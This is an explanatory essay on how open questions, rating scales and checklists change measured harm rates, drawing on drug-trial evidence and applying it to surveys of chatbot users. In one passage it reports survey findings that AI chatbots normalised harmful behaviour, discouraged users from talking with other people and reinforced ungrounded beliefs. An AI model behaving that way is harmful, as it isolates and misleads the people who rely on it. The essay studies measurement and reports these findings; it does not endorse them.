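# Open questions and checklists: how the way users are asked changes measured rates of AI harm

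## What is a harm rate, and what does each kind of question ask for?

A harm rate is the share of a defined group of people who report at least one harm over a defined period. Clinical trials have long produced such rates for medicines, and researchers now produce them for AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Both kinds of study rely heavily on what people say about themselves, which depends on elicitation, meaning the wording, format, timing and channel of the question. Participants in drug trials report far more symptoms when they are given a list than when they are asked a general question such as "how have you been feeling?", and anyone who surveys chatbot users faces the same choice of format.

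Marta, an invented user, has spent most evenings of the past month talking to a chatbot. In that month she slept badly for about a week. The chatbot gave her one wrong answer, an incorrect refund deadline, which she noticed before it cost her anything. She also argued with her partner about her screen time.

Suppose a researcher asks Marta an open question, which names no particular harm and lets her answer in her own words, such as "How have you been finding the chatbot?" Marta says that it is handy for work emails and once got a date wrong. She doesn't mention the bad nights, because she doesn't connect them with the chatbot, or the argument, because it feels private. Someone then has to read her answer and code it. A strict coder records no harm, while a looser one treats the wrong date as a complaint and records a harm.

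A general rating question would ask Marta for one overall judgement on a closed scale, such as how often her experience was harmful in the past month, from "never" to "very often". It differs from a checklist because it lists no specific harms, and from an open question because it gives her no room to describe anything. Marta thinks back over the month, finds it mostly good, and picks "rarely". The harm rate includes her if the researcher counts every answer above "never", but not if the researcher counts only "often" and "very often".

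A checklist names harms or symptoms, and the respondent marks each one as present or absent, or rates it. If Marta receives a checklist that includes trouble sleeping, inaccurate information and conflict with someone close to her, she ticks all three. The researcher can then count her as one person with at least one harm, or count her answers as three reports of harm.

She might also have written to the company without anyone asking, which would make hers a spontaneous report. ICH's *Post-Approval Safety Data* (2025), a guideline from the international council that harmonises drug regulation, uses the term only for reports that reach a company or authority outside any organised data collection, even when news coverage or a lawsuit has prompted many of them. Some trial publications describe replies to an open question as "unsolicited", although a researcher asked for them. *CONSORT Harms 2022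 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), a guideline on how trials should report harms, advises against this usage.

General enquiries also vary. *Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey of malaria researchers, collected the phrases they used in their own studies. Some researchers asked how the participant had been feeling, some whether there had been any change or new complaint, and some whether a child had had "any serious side effect from the drug". The last question names no symptom, but it limits the answer to serious events that the parent blames on the drug.

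### Events, reactions and what the chatbot did

Marta's week of bad sleep is an adverse event, meaning an unwanted occurrence after an exposure, whether or not the exposure caused it. The chatbot may have kept her up, or a heatwave may have. The event is an adverse reaction only if there is reason to think the chatbot caused it, and that judgement is called attribution. ICH makes the same distinction for medicines, where a reaction requires that a causal link be "at least a reasonable possibility". However, for regulatory purposes a spontaneous report counts as a reaction even when the person reporting says nothing about cause, so the reporting channel alone can determine the attribution.

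Most of the problems people report on a checklist would be there without the exposure being studied. Eliasen, Kreiner and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic Symptoms*, analysed a survey of 36,163 adults in the Capital Region of Denmark, conducted in 2006 and 2007, before today's chatbots existed. Sleeplessness had bothered 33.5% of them in the previous 14 days. A checklist that includes "trouble sleeping" will therefore record many sleep problems among chatbot users that are unrelated to chatbots, and researchers can't tell how many without a comparison group.

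Attribution is an obvious but unreliable remedy. Junqueira and colleagues point out that causation is hard to determine, that assessors may apply their methods inconsistently, and that an assessor who knows which treatment a person received may be biased. Readers often can't check these judgments. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 184 drug trials in leading medical journals, 89% of which did not report who decided whether a harm was attributable to the drug.

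It also matters when an event is attributed to the chatbot or treatment. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, and its form for second-hand accounts asks "What is the type of harm caused?", which people can answer only if they have already blamed the chatbot. In *Developing a process for assessing the safety*, researchers testing a digital mental health treatment went through a checklist with each participant, wrote down every event, and only then recorded, separately, how severe it was and whether it was related to the treatment. Their data can yield a rate of events or a rate of reactions, while the chatbot form can yield only a rate of reactions.

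An AI system's behaviour and harm to its user are separate facts, so a question about one is a poor substitute for a question about the other. This distinction matters more for chatbots than for tablets, because a tablet doesn't give advice. The chatbot gave Marta the wrong refund date, but nothing happened to her as a result. If she had missed the deadline and lost the money, the error would also have harmed her. She could just as easily lose a week of sleep to conversations in which every answer was accurate and kind.

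Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health concerns and had used AI for emotional support, and asked separately about the AI's behaviour and about harm. Of these adults, 54.0% reported at least one of three harm-facilitating behaviours by an AI: normalising a harmful behaviour, discouraging them from talking with other people, or reinforcing an ungrounded belief. Only 3.0% said that their interactions were harmful, destabilising or worsening often or very often. The 54.0% is a rate of reported AI behaviour and should not be quoted as a harm rate. Nor does the whole gap between the figures represent bad behaviour that did no damage, because reporting any one of the three behaviours put a person into the larger figure, while the smaller one required a high answer on a general rating question.

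Marta could not have reported her wrong date in that questionnaire, because its fifteen AI behaviours do not include a plain factual error. Her sleep and her argument fit best under an item on using AI "even when it interferes with sleep, work, school, relationships", which the researchers treat as a sign of reliance and not as a harm.

### The parts of a harm rate

Even if everyone remembered and reported everything perfectly, a harm rate would still depend on four decisions: whom the researcher counts, over what period, above what severity, and whether the harm must be attributed to the AI. The invented figures below show how much these decisions can change the rate. Twenty-five people have accounts with a chatbot, and 20 of them used it in the past month. Ten of those 20 had at least one unwanted experience that month. Each row after the first changes the definition, but the experiences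 stay the same.

| Definition | People counted as harmed | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past-month users, past month, any severity, any cause | 10 of 20 | 50% |
| Same, but among all account holders | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Same, but among daily users only | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Same as first row, but in the past week | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Same as first row, but only harms that disrupted a day or more | 4 of 20 | 20% |
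| Same as first row, but only harms the user blames on the chatbot | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Past week, disrupted a day or more, and blamed on the chatbot | 1 of 20 | 5% |

A headline could truthfully carry 5% or 75%.

Harm rates in real studies vary by comparable amounts. Even a single trial can count different groups of people for different outcomes. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial of a drug for a growth disorder that analysed harms among everyone who took at least one dose, but benefits among everyone randomised. For chatbots, the equivalent choice is between all adults, all users, and people who use chatbots for emotional support, and those groups differ greatly in size.

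*Patterns of symptoms possibly indicative of cancer and associated help-seeking behaviour* reports how many of the same 16,778 UK residents had at least one of the same 25 symptoms over two periods. The rate was 69.4% for the last month and 80.0% for the last year. The yearly rate was far less than twelve times the monthly one, as one would expect when most people have a symptom to report in any given month. The timing of the period can matter more than its length. Junqueira and colleagues describe a trial that looked for a clotting disorder on days 1 to 5 after surgery, although the disorder appears 5 to 14 days after treatment with heparin starts, so a low rate from that trial would have been very little evidence about heparin.

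Severity changed the Danish figures the most. At least one of 19 symptoms had bothered 94.9% of respondents, but only 39.6% had found any of them considerably bothersome. For sleeplessness alone, the share fell from 33.5% to 6.6%. Counting people with "at least one" symptom also raised the total in Eliasen and colleagues' data. Tiredness, the most common symptom, affected 60.7%, and the other 18 items added 34 percentage points. (A splitting headache is severe but not serious, because in drug regulation "serious" refers to outcomes such as death, hospitalisation or lasting disability.) Junqueira and colleagues would prefer trials to apply no threshold when selecting which harms to report, and note that for healthy people even a minor harm may tip the balance against an intervention.

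### Which answers are right?

So far we have assumed that people answer perfectly. In practice they forget, misunderstand and hold back, and two measures describe how accurately a question identifies who had a harm. Sensitivity is the percentage of people who had the harm who are counted as having had it. Specificity is the percentage of people who did not have the harm who are counted as not having had it. Suppose 100 chatbot users, 20 of whom had a harm, answer both an open question and a checklist.

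| | 20 people who had a harm | 80 people who did not | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 8 report it, 12 do not | 0 report one, 80 do not | 8% |
| Checklist | 18 report it, 2 do not | 8 report one, 72 do not | 26% |

The open question has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 100%. The checklist scores 90% on both. Neither gives the true rate of 20%. The checklist is right about nine people in ten in each group, but it overestimates the rate because the unharmed group is four times as large, so false reports outnumber the harms it misses. This gets worse when harms are rarer. If only 2 of the 100 people had been harmed, a specificity of 90% would produce about ten false reports.

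Whether those eight extra ticks are errors depends on the definition of harm. For example, one tick might come from a man who slept badly because a neighbour's dog kept him awake. His tick is correct if the researcher is counting adverse events, but it is a false positive if she is counting adverse reactions, because the dog caused his bad sleep. The checklist's specificity therefore changes with the definition, and a claim that checklists "over-report" can't be assessed without knowing which of the two the checklist was meant to find.

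The larger difficulty is that real studies seldom have the columns of that table. Physical examinations and laboratory tests can detect some adverse events, but no test shows that a person feels sick or has a headache. The participant is often the only source of information about subjective symptoms like these, as Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018) note in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*. They found no consensus on how to ask. Even more thorough questioning can miss events. *How experiences become data* examines drug trials in which a checklist detected more than a general enquiry did, but later in-depth interviews brought up events that participants had not mentioned in response to either.

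Researchers can isolate the effect of a question without knowing the true rate of harm. In a split-ballot experiment, they randomly give respondents different versions of a question, so that the wording is the only systematic difference between the groups. Suppose the true rate is 20%, and two random halves of a large sample of chatbot users return 8% and 26%. The question format would be responsible for the gap, but the experiment wouldn't reveal the true rate. If the same two figures came from separate surveys, the gap couldn't be attributed to format, because the surveys would probably also differ in the people included, the period covered and how severe a harm had to be to count.

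## How much do reported side effects change when the question changes?

In 2006, Bent, Padula and Avins published *Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events*, which reports a split-ballot experiment they ran inside a drug trial. The trial tested saw palmetto, a herbal remedy, in men aged 50 and over with an enlarged prostate. Every man first took a placebo for a month. The researchers had told the men it was a study drug, according to *Questioning Patients About Adverse Medical Events*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry. At the end of the month, 214 men answered a written question about their health since the last visit. The researchers used a computer-generated sequence to assign each man one version of the question.

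Seventy men answered "Did you have any significant medical problem since the last study visit?" Another 70 answered a more explicit open question, which asked whether a medical problem had limited their usual activities for more than a day. In both of these groups, a man who said yes then named the problem. The other 74 men went through a checklist of 53 symptoms, grouped by part of the body. Allen and colleagues give the counts in their review:

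| Question | Men | Events reported | Events per man | Men reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant medical problem | 70 | 11 | 0.16 | 10 (14%) |
| A problem that limited activities for over a day | 70 | 14 | 0.20 | 9 (13%) |
| Checklist of 53 symptoms | 74 | 238 | 3.2 | 57 (77%) |

The harm rate from the checklist was 5.4 times the rate from the question about significant problems and 6.0 times the rate from the question about limited activities. The ratios for events per man were larger, about 20 and 16, because men who reported any events reported more of them on the checklist (4.2 each, against 1.1 for the "significant" question). It is therefore fair to describe the checklist rate as either five or twenty times the "significant" rate, depending on whether one counts people or events. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference between the checklist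 and the "significant" question, which was 63 percentage points (95% confidence interval 50 to 75).

### What the placebo month shows

The men were taking a placebo, so the true rate of adverse reactions to saw palmetto was zero in all three groups, yet the checklist produced a harm rate of 77%. If the researchers had given everyone saw palmetto for that month, with no placebo group, they could easily have blamed the herb for symptoms the men would have had anyway.

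The 238 reports may still be true. These were older men with urinary trouble, and a list of 53 symptoms will include some that many such men have in an ordinary month. Some of the symptoms may also have been nocebo effects, brought on by the men's expectation of side effects. The experiment can't separate nocebo effects from ordinary symptoms because it had no group of men who took nothing. But all three groups believed the same thing about their pills during the month, so their expectations don't explain why one group reported so much more than the others.

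*Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects reported by patients* suggests that researchers can avoid collecting such everyday symptoms by asking about adverse events without naming any. Bent and colleagues' results suggest that this works only partly, since about one man in seven still reported a medical problem when the question named none.

Bent and colleagues changed the severity threshold along with the question format, so no one can say how much of the gap is due to each. A man who had a mild headache should tick "headache" on a checklist but say no to both open questions, because his headache was not significant and didn't keep him from doing anything. The threshold could account for a good deal of the gap, since a stricter one more than halved the rate in the Danish symptom survey, where the format stayed the same. A fourth group, asked only "how have you been feeling?",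 would have helped to separate the two effects.

### Other experiments with separate groups

Allen and colleagues searched for studies, up to March 2015, that compared ways drug trials did or could ask people about adverse events. They found 33, the earliest from 1967. Database searches turned up only 19, and the other 14 came from reference lists and similar sources, so they may well have missed some. In 25 of the studies, researchers used two or more methods with the same people, and in the other eight they used different methods with different groups.

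Of those eight studies, only Bent and colleagues' trial and the experiments by Ciccolunghi and Chaudri (1975) and Spilker and Kessler (1987) clearly describe random allocation. Ciccolunghi and Chaudri sent forms to employees of a research company in Switzerland through the internal mail. Each form had three blank lines for symptoms, ten blank lines, or a checklist of 38 items. Many employees never returned theirs, and the type of form may have affected who did. Spilker and Kessler asked pharmacy staff, students and faculty in the United States about the past 72 hours, giving them either blank spaces or a checklist of 25 symptoms. Borghi and colleagues (1984) also report random allocation but don't say how they did it. During a trial of two drugs, they gave Italian patients with high blood pressure a blank card or a checklist of 49 items.

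| Study | At least one event, open question | At least one event, checklist | Ratio, people | Ratio, events per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bent, "significant" problem | 14% | 77% | 5.4 | 20 |
| Bent, limited activities | 13% | 77% | 6.0 | 16 |
| Ciccolunghi, three lines | 41% | 89% | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Ciccolunghi, ten lines | 36% | 89% | 2.5 | 9.7 |
| Borghi, on oxprenolol | 45% | 65% | 1.4 | 2.8 (both drugs) |
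| Borghi, on chlorthalidone | 57% | 69% | 1.2 | 2.8 (both drugs) |
| Spilker | 80% | 93% | 1.2 | 2.0 |

People reported more on the checklist in every row, but the size of the increase varies greatly, so no single multiplier converts an open-question rate into a checklist rate. This is partly because the harm rate can't exceed 100%. If 80% of people already report something on a blank form, a checklist can raise the rate by at most a quarter, however many extra symptoms it brings out. The number of events has no such limit, and it doubled in Spilker and Kessler's study.

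The rates from open questions also vary more between studies (13% to 80%) than the rates from checklists do (65% to 93%). This is weaker evidence than the comparison within each row, because the studies involved different people and periods. But the variation fits the wording of the open questions, since Spilker and Kessler asked for symptoms of any severity, while Bent and colleagues asked for medical problems that were significant or got in the way of daily life.

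Allen and colleagues' abstract gives the effect as a risk ratio, the share of people who report an event when asked an open question divided by the share who report one on a checklist. Its range of 0.12 to 0.64 appears to be a mistake, because the two figures match differences between shares in the review's tables. For Bent and colleagues' question about limited activities, the shares were 13% and 77%, which gives a ratio of 0.17 and a difference of 0.64. For Spilker and Kessler, the ratio is 0.87 and the difference is 0.12. Risk ratios calculated from the review's own counts range from 0.17 to 0.87. The mistake reverses the order of the studies. A risk ratio of 0.12 would be a very large effect, but the figure comes from the study with one of the smallest.

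Allen and colleagues didn't combine the results into one average, and the studies seem too different for that. Some researchers counted events, others counted people, and a few reported only means, medians or their own score combining frequency and severity. Some asked about any adverse event and others about a single one, such as a cough. One experiment lasted ten minutes, while others ran for 24 weeks. The checklists ranged from six items to 252. By the reviewers' count, only six of the 26 studies run inside trials made it clear that the events were new or had worsened since treatment began.

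### Asking the same person twice

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who gave the same people an open question and then a checklist, and the gaps are again large. Sheftell and colleagues (2004) asked 415 people who took triptans, a class of migraine drug, about adverse events. The share reporting at least one rose from 28% on a blank form to 60% on a 49-item checklist. Reilly and Zbrozek (1992) telephoned 92 people with high blood pressure before treatment began in a drug trial, so the trial drug could not have caused their symptoms. When asked an open question about the past week, 30% reported a symptom, and 91% did when the interviewer went through a list.

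Some of these studies changed more than the format of the question. Perez-Lloret and colleagues (2012) asked 203 people with Parkinson's disease whether they had noticed "any unpleasant effects" of their medications in the previous week, and 42% said they had. All 203 then reported something on a checklist. But the open question asked only about effects that people attributed to their medicines, while the checklist covered events from any cause. In the largest study of this kind, Rosenthal and colleagues (1996) found rates of 13% with an open question and 50% with a checklist among 5,559 people with high blood pressure. They counted an answer to the open question only if it matched an item on the checklist, which lowers the 13% figure.

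Asking twice also has a built-in problem called priming, in which the first question changes the answer to the second. Suppose a woman thinks back over her week to answer the open question and mentions a headache on Tuesday. When she gets the checklist a few minutes later, she still has the headache in mind and ticks it. She may also tick the dizziness that came with it, which she hadn't thought worth mentioning. Because the open question influenced her checklist answers, nobody knows what she would have ticked if she had seen only the list.

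People may also report less in answer to open questions when they know a checklist is coming. Jacobson and colleagues (1987) tested an interview for psychiatric drug trials that began with general questions and then reviewed 23 body systems. The full review found 6.7 times as many events as the general questions. In an overlapping group of 88 patients, however, the general questions found 1.6 times as many events per assessment when staff asked them on their own as when they were part of the longer interview. If that difference is due to the format, studies that use both methods in one interview underestimate how many events open questions find on their own.

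A few researchers recorded only the additional events that each new method brought out, so the total couldn't fall. Greenhill and colleagues (2004) interviewed the families of 59 children who had recently started psychiatric medicines. Three general questions produced 48 events, 18 questions about known drug effects added 16, and a 24-question review of the body added another 129. In the antimalarial trials described in *How experiences become data*, a checklist added one event to the six already recorded at the South African site and 20 to the 23 already recorded at the Tanzanian site. Allen and colleagues, who include the researchers behind those trials, argue that such figures are still useful because they show what a trial gains by adding a list to an open question. That seems right, but the figures don't show what would happen if a trial replaced one with the other.

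Priming can't be the main explanation for the overall pattern, because the people in Bent and colleagues' experiment answered only one version of the question and the gap was as large as in almost any study that asked people twice. The review has other weaknesses. Only one of the 33 reports mentions blinding the investigator to the answers being compared. Researchers who found no difference between methods may not have published their results. No study had an independent record of what participants had experienced, so the review is much better evidence that checklists produce more reports than that the extra reports are accurate.

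### The exceptions

Allen and colleagues single out three results that don't fit the pattern. In one, Hermans and colleagues (1994) asked 205 people in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, "How have you felt since your last visit?" They then handed out a six-item checklist: swollen ankles, headache, flushing, palpitations, dizziness and nausea. At the first assessment, 10% reported something to the open question and 19% on the checklist. At the later one, the figures were 26% and 31%, a difference that could easily be chance, although the checklist still produced about twice as many events. Someone with a cough or a rash could report it only in answer to the open question, because neither was on the list. The result is therefore more a reason to expect less from short checklists than evidence that format makes no difference.

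De Vries and colleagues (2014) found the only real reversal. They asked 78 people with diabetes to record any symptoms in a daily diary for three months. The participants then filled in an online checklist about either the past four weeks or the whole three months. With the diary as the standard and symptoms grouped by body system, the checklist had a sensitivity of 33% for both periods. Only 10% of checklist reports matched the diary for the four-week period, and 51% for the three-month period. The four-week figures rest on very few cases, and the confidence interval for that sensitivity runs from 4% to 78%.

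The diary and the checklist differed in timing as well as format. People answered the diary's open question every day about that day, while the checklist's closed questions required them to recall weeks or months at once. Timing is the likelier explanation for the reversal. Asking an open question roughly 90 times is very different from asking it once at a clinic visit, and most of the open questions in the review were asked only occasionally.

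The third exception, a trial by Brent and colleagues (2009), is probably not an exception. It treated 334 adolescents whose depression had not responded to an earlier drug. Partway through, the researchers stopped relying on spontaneous reports of self-harm and began assessing every patient weekly with a rating scale. Allen and colleagues say in the text of their review that suicide attempts were reported more often under the spontaneous method, but their table shows the opposite, with attempts recorded for 7 of 181 patients (3.9%) under spontaneous reporting and 10 of 153 (6.5%) under the rating scale. That difference is well within chance. The gaps were larger for suicidal events as a whole (8.8% and 20.9%) and for self-injury without suicidal intent (2.2% and 17.6%). The two groups joined the trial at different times, so the change of method may not explain all of these differences.

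*Antidepressants in paediatric depression* notes that most trials of antidepressants in young people relied on spontaneous reports of suicidal events. It cites a comparison in which this method underestimated the rate by a factor of 2.5. Brent and colleagues' figures give a factor of 2.4.

### Does it matter how an open question is worded?

Two experiments compared open questions with each other, and neither found a clear difference. Bent and colleagues' two versions produced rates of 14% and 13%. In Ciccolunghi and Chaudri's study, employees given ten blank lines to answer in reported slightly fewer symptoms than those given three.

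The wording of an open question may still matter. Bent and colleagues had 70 men in each group, so their result is compatible with either question having a rate 10 percentage points higher than the other, which is a lot when the rates are about 14%. Both of their questions also set a high bar for what counted. Evidence from outside drug trials suggests that small changes in wording can matter. *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* reports an experiment on how doctors invite patients to raise further concerns. Asking with the word "some" greatly reduced the number of concerns that went unaddressed, while the researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of asking with "any" from the control condition. Bent and colleagues asked about "any significant medical problem". The primary care experiment measured unmet concerns, not adverse events, so it doesn't show that "some" would have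 raised their 14%, but that would be easy to test.

### How researchers ask now

Recent reviews of particular treatments suggest that researchers still haven't settled on a method and often don't say which one they used. *Pain‐Related Outcome Domains and Measures in Randomized Controlled Trials* covers 35 studies of treatments for acute abdominal pain. Researchers assessed side effects in 28 of them, typically with open questions or an unspecified method. None mentioned an instrument for measuring side effects, and four of the 28 reported no results for them.

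Researchers who study electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve through the ear use a wider mix of methods. *Development and feasibility testing of the taVNS adverse events questionnaire* reviews 71 studies of this treatment, of which 61 gave enough detail to identify the method. Researchers used symptom scales in 26 studies and open questions in nine, and some combined several methods. In studies with one to five sessions, they mostly used structured questionnaires and scales, while in longer studies they mostly relied on patients' own reports, observation and diaries. Because the short and long studies differ in format as well as duration, comparing their harm rates could make longer treatment look safer than it is.

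## Why does a list produce more reports?

A checklist could raise the measured rate of harm in two ways. It could prompt people to report experiences they would otherwise have left out, or it could add reports of things that didn't happen, happened at another time or had nothing to do with the exposure. Both probably occur, and whether the higher figure is closer to the truth depends on how much each contributes.

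### From an experience to an answer

Researchers usually approach this question with a 1984 account by the psychologist Roger Tourangeau (in Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, *Background Papers*). He argues that to answer a question, a person has to understand it, recall the relevant facts, judge them if the question requires it, and report an answer. His example is a woman asked whether she has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. She may misunderstand which two weeks the interviewer means, remember two similar visits as one, misjudge whether a visit was recent enough, or leave one out because it embarrasses her.

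People don't always go through these stages in order, and some choose an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking. Martin (2006) adds in *Survey Questionnaire Construction* that little research shows people go through the stages at all. Tourangeau (2018) accepts in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* that his account neglects motivation and the social side of an interview. His account is still a useful guide to where an answer can go wrong.

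Allen and colleagues expect the same stages to apply to questions about side effects, but say little is known about how the different methods work. The most direct evidence comes from their earlier interview study, *How experiences become data*, which they ran within two trials of how an antimalarial drug interacts with HIV medicines. In South Africa, 18 HIV-positive volunteers without malaria spent four days on a hospital ward. In Tanzania, 80 patients, most of them HIV-positive, attended a rural hospital as outpatients. At two visits, staff asked each person a general question about their health and then immediately went through a checklist.

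Among people who attended both visits, 15 of 16 in South Africa and 65 of 76 in Tanzania gave different answers under the two methods. The checklist brought out more adverse events and nearly doubled the number of medical history items the Tanzanian patients reported, adding 245 to the original 285. The researchers then interviewed 27 people who had added something on the checklist and asked them why. Each interview lasted one to two hours and took place away from the trial site.

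Some volunteers had understood the general question more narrowly than the staff intended. One South African volunteer replied, "No, I was not sick at all. Just only coughing, flu". Another didn't mention that she was blind in one eye until someone asked specifically. Interviewees tended to count an illness as "bad" only if it had put them in hospital, which left out tuberculosis treated at home. A list corrects this by showing people what counts, including minor things. This helps because, according to Martin, people don't believe an interviewer wants to hear everything, even when asked for everything. Marta, the invented chatbot user, would probably take "How have you been finding the chatbot?" as a question about the product. If she saw "trouble sleeping" on a list, she would know that the researcher also wanted to hear about her sleep.

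Many interviewees said they had forgotten problems, especially ones that were minor, came and went, or had already cleared up. They found the checklist a great help because recognising a headache on a list is easier than searching a month of memories for anything unpleasant.

Some of the improvement in recall may come from the checklist's length rather than its items. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe experiments that compared the question "What health problems have you had in the past year?" with a version that put two sentences of padding before it, neither of which named a symptom. People who heard the longer version reported more health problems. The experimenters thought the extra length gave people time to think and made the question seem more important. A checklist of 53 items does both, so a slower and more careful open question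 might produce some of the extra reports without naming any symptoms.

People also left out events that they judged not worth reporting. Some Tanzanian patients did not mention symptoms that they blamed on their work rather than on malaria. Others mentioned only their main complaint because they expected its treatment to deal with the rest. Volunteers on the South African ward compared symptoms, and might conclude that one was unrelated to the trial if nobody else had it. These people were deciding what had caused an event before the staff had heard about it. A list item such as "diarrhoea" removes most of that decision, provided that it asks whether they had diarrhoea and not whether the drug caused it.

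The last obstacle is unwillingness to report. A printed item can make an embarrassing problem easier to mention, since it suggests that other people have the problem too and that the researcher won't be shocked. In the South African trial, two volunteers described sexual dysfunction or poor memory only in the long interviews. Neither problem was on the checklist. Both said they had thought these problems irrelevant and untreatable, though they may also have been embarrassed. Martin makes the opposite point, that open questions may draw fuller reports of behaviour others disapprove of because they don't suggest which answers are normal. Whether a list helps therefore depends on what is on it and how the items are worded.

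A list does much less for people who fear the consequences of an honest answer. South African volunteers told interviewers about others who had hidden a stomach illness, laxative use or missed HIV medicines for fear of being removed from the trial. In Tanzania, where HIV patients had been told not to use traditional remedies, one patient said that anyone who had taken them "must lie" to the doctor. The researchers doubt that a checklist alone would overcome such fears. That seems right, because ticking a box can get someone removed from a trial as easily as saying so aloud.

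The interviews don't show how common each reason was. The researchers chose people whose answers had differed, and it is easy to say "I forgot" to a researcher who has just pointed out an omission. When the researchers raised the stories about hidden illness in group discussions, the South African volunteers denied that anyone hid illness.

### How lists add false reports

The wording of an item can suggest an answer. Martin describes an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed people films of car accidents and asked some of them "Did you see a broken headlight?" and others "Did you see the broken headlight?" The second version implies that a headlight broke, and more people said yes to it, whether or not the film showed one. A plain checklist item such as "headache" implies very little, but "Which of these side effects have you had?" implies that the person had side effects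 and that the listed symptoms are side effects.

A list can also lead people to report a real event that happened outside the period in question. People tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call telescoping. If Marta's argument with her partner was six weeks ago, an item about conflict may remind her of it, and she may tick it on a form about the past month. Kalton and Schuman note that memory aids raise the number of events people report, but that more telescoping may account for part of the increase.

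Some people agree with whatever statement they are given. Kalton and Schuman summarise a split-ballot experiment by the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. One group was asked whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the other whether they agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. In the first group 59.6% agreed, but in the second only 43.2% disagreed. The two percentages should have been the same if wording made no difference.

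That 16-point gap concerns opinions about crime, and the wording of a question probably sways people less when it asks whether they vomited last week. The format of the list also affects whether careless answers raise or lower the rate. Agreeing by habit inflates the rate when a list requires a yes or no to every item. On a list where people tick whatever applies, the lazy response is to stop reading and leave the rest blank, which lowers the rate.

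Reports of ordinary background symptoms, by contrast, are true, and become errors only when someone counts them as reactions. The Swiss company employees, American pharmacy staff and students, and Danish adults in three of the studies already described were not taking a trial drug. Given lists of 19 to 38 symptoms, between 89% and 95% of them reported at least one. Some were no doubt taking ordinary medicines, so these aren't rates for people free of all drugs, but they do show that nearly everyone will report something on a moderately long list. One of the clinicians in *How experiences become data* worried about this, saying that "people's lives are full of minor mishaps".

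The nocebo effect is harder to classify. Trial participants may come to expect harm from the description of possible side effects they receive before consenting, and AI users may come to expect it from news coverage. One South African volunteer recalled being "busy trying to look for side-effects". Someone who expects harm may develop a symptom, or notice one they would otherwise have ignored. In both cases the person does experience the symptom, but is mistaken in blaming the tablet's ingredients.

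Timing limits how far the nocebo effect can explain the gap between lists and open questions. A checklist that Marta first sees at the end of the month can't have caused a headache she had two weeks earlier, though it might make her notice an ache she has now. If she fills in the same list every week, she will know what to look out for, which may affect her later answers. The nocebo effect is therefore a better explanation for high rates under every method, or for rates that rise over repeated checklists, than for the gap in a survey that asks once.

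### The arithmetic of long lists

A long list can produce a high harm rate even when every item on it is rare. Suppose that a person ticks each of *n* items with the same probability *p*, and that ticking one doesn't change the chance of ticking another. The probability of ticking nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the share of people with at least one tick is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 53 items in Bent and colleagues' trial, a probability of 2.7% per item would produce the 77% they found.

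The table applies the formula to four lengths of checklist from the studies that Allen and colleagues reviewed.

| Items on the list | At least one tick, if each item has a 1% chance | At least one tick, if each item has a 2.7% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 15% |
| 25 | 22% | 50% |
| 53 | 41% | 77% |
| 252 | 92% | 99.9% |

If the ticks in the 1% column are all false, each item on the 53-item list has a specificity of 99%. The list as a whole has a specificity of only 59%, because 41% of people with no symptoms would still tick at least one item and be counted in the harm rate.

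Real symptoms are not independent, which lowers the share of people who report at least one. A man with flu may tick fever, headache and tiredness together, and a careless man may tick half the items. This concentrates the ticks in fewer people, so more people have none. In Bent and colleagues' study, 74 men made 238 reports on 53 items, an average of 6.1% per item rather than 2.7%. If those reports had been independent, about 96% of the men, or 71 of the 74, would have reported something, but only 57 did. Differences in how common the symptoms were can't explain the shortfall, because for a given average they would raise the figure expected under independence above 96%.

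Bunching could shrink the contribution of false reports much further. If nine people in ten never tick an item falsely, and the tenth falsely ticks each item with a probability of 10%, the average is still 1% per item, but only about 10% of people have a false report, compared with 41% before. Bunching therefore lowers the share of people who falsely report harm, but a count of events would still include the same number of false ticks, roughly one for every two people. Nobody knows the true rate of false ticks on a symptom checklist or how tightly they bunch, so the 41% illustrates the risk of long lists and is not an estimate for any of them.

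### Evidence from other surveys

If lists work by reminding people and showing them what counts, they should have similar effects on subjects other than health. Schuman and Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Some got an open question and others a card with five answers. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.1% of the people with the card chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment, while 21.3% gave a comparable answer to the open question. For chances of advancement, the figures were 17.2% and 1.8%. After the 2008 presidential election, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that 58% of voters said the economy had mattered most to them when it was on a list of issues, while 35% named it without a list.

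These experiments are only loosely comparable to symptom checklists because each person had to choose one answer, so every gain for a listed option was a loss for something else. Nearly 60% of the open answers about jobs fell outside the five categories on the card, but almost nobody who had the card gave an answer outside those categories. Another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, which Martin describes, asked for the country's most important problem just as a cold spell had raised fears of an energy shortage. One in five people asked the open question named food or energy shortages. The list did not include these, and only one person who received it mentioned them.

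The US National Crime Victimization Survey offers a closer parallel, because it asks people about bad things that happened to them. Its designers had found that people left out crimes that they forgot or didn't think of as crimes, such as violence within the family. The old questions were already fairly specific, for example "Did anyone beat you up, attack you, or hit you with something". The new ones, which the survey introduced in 1992, gave many more examples, including a frying pan as a weapon, and asked people to mention an incident even if they weren't certain it was a crime. They also acknowledged that unwanted sexual acts are "often difficult to talk about" and then asked about them directly. For 18 months, half the sample answered the old questions and half the new. Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor (1997), in *Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates*, compare the results for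 1992:

| Crimes per 1,000 people | Old questions | New questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 5.9 | 6.1 | 1.03 |
| Aggravated assault | 9.0 | 11.1 | 1.23 |
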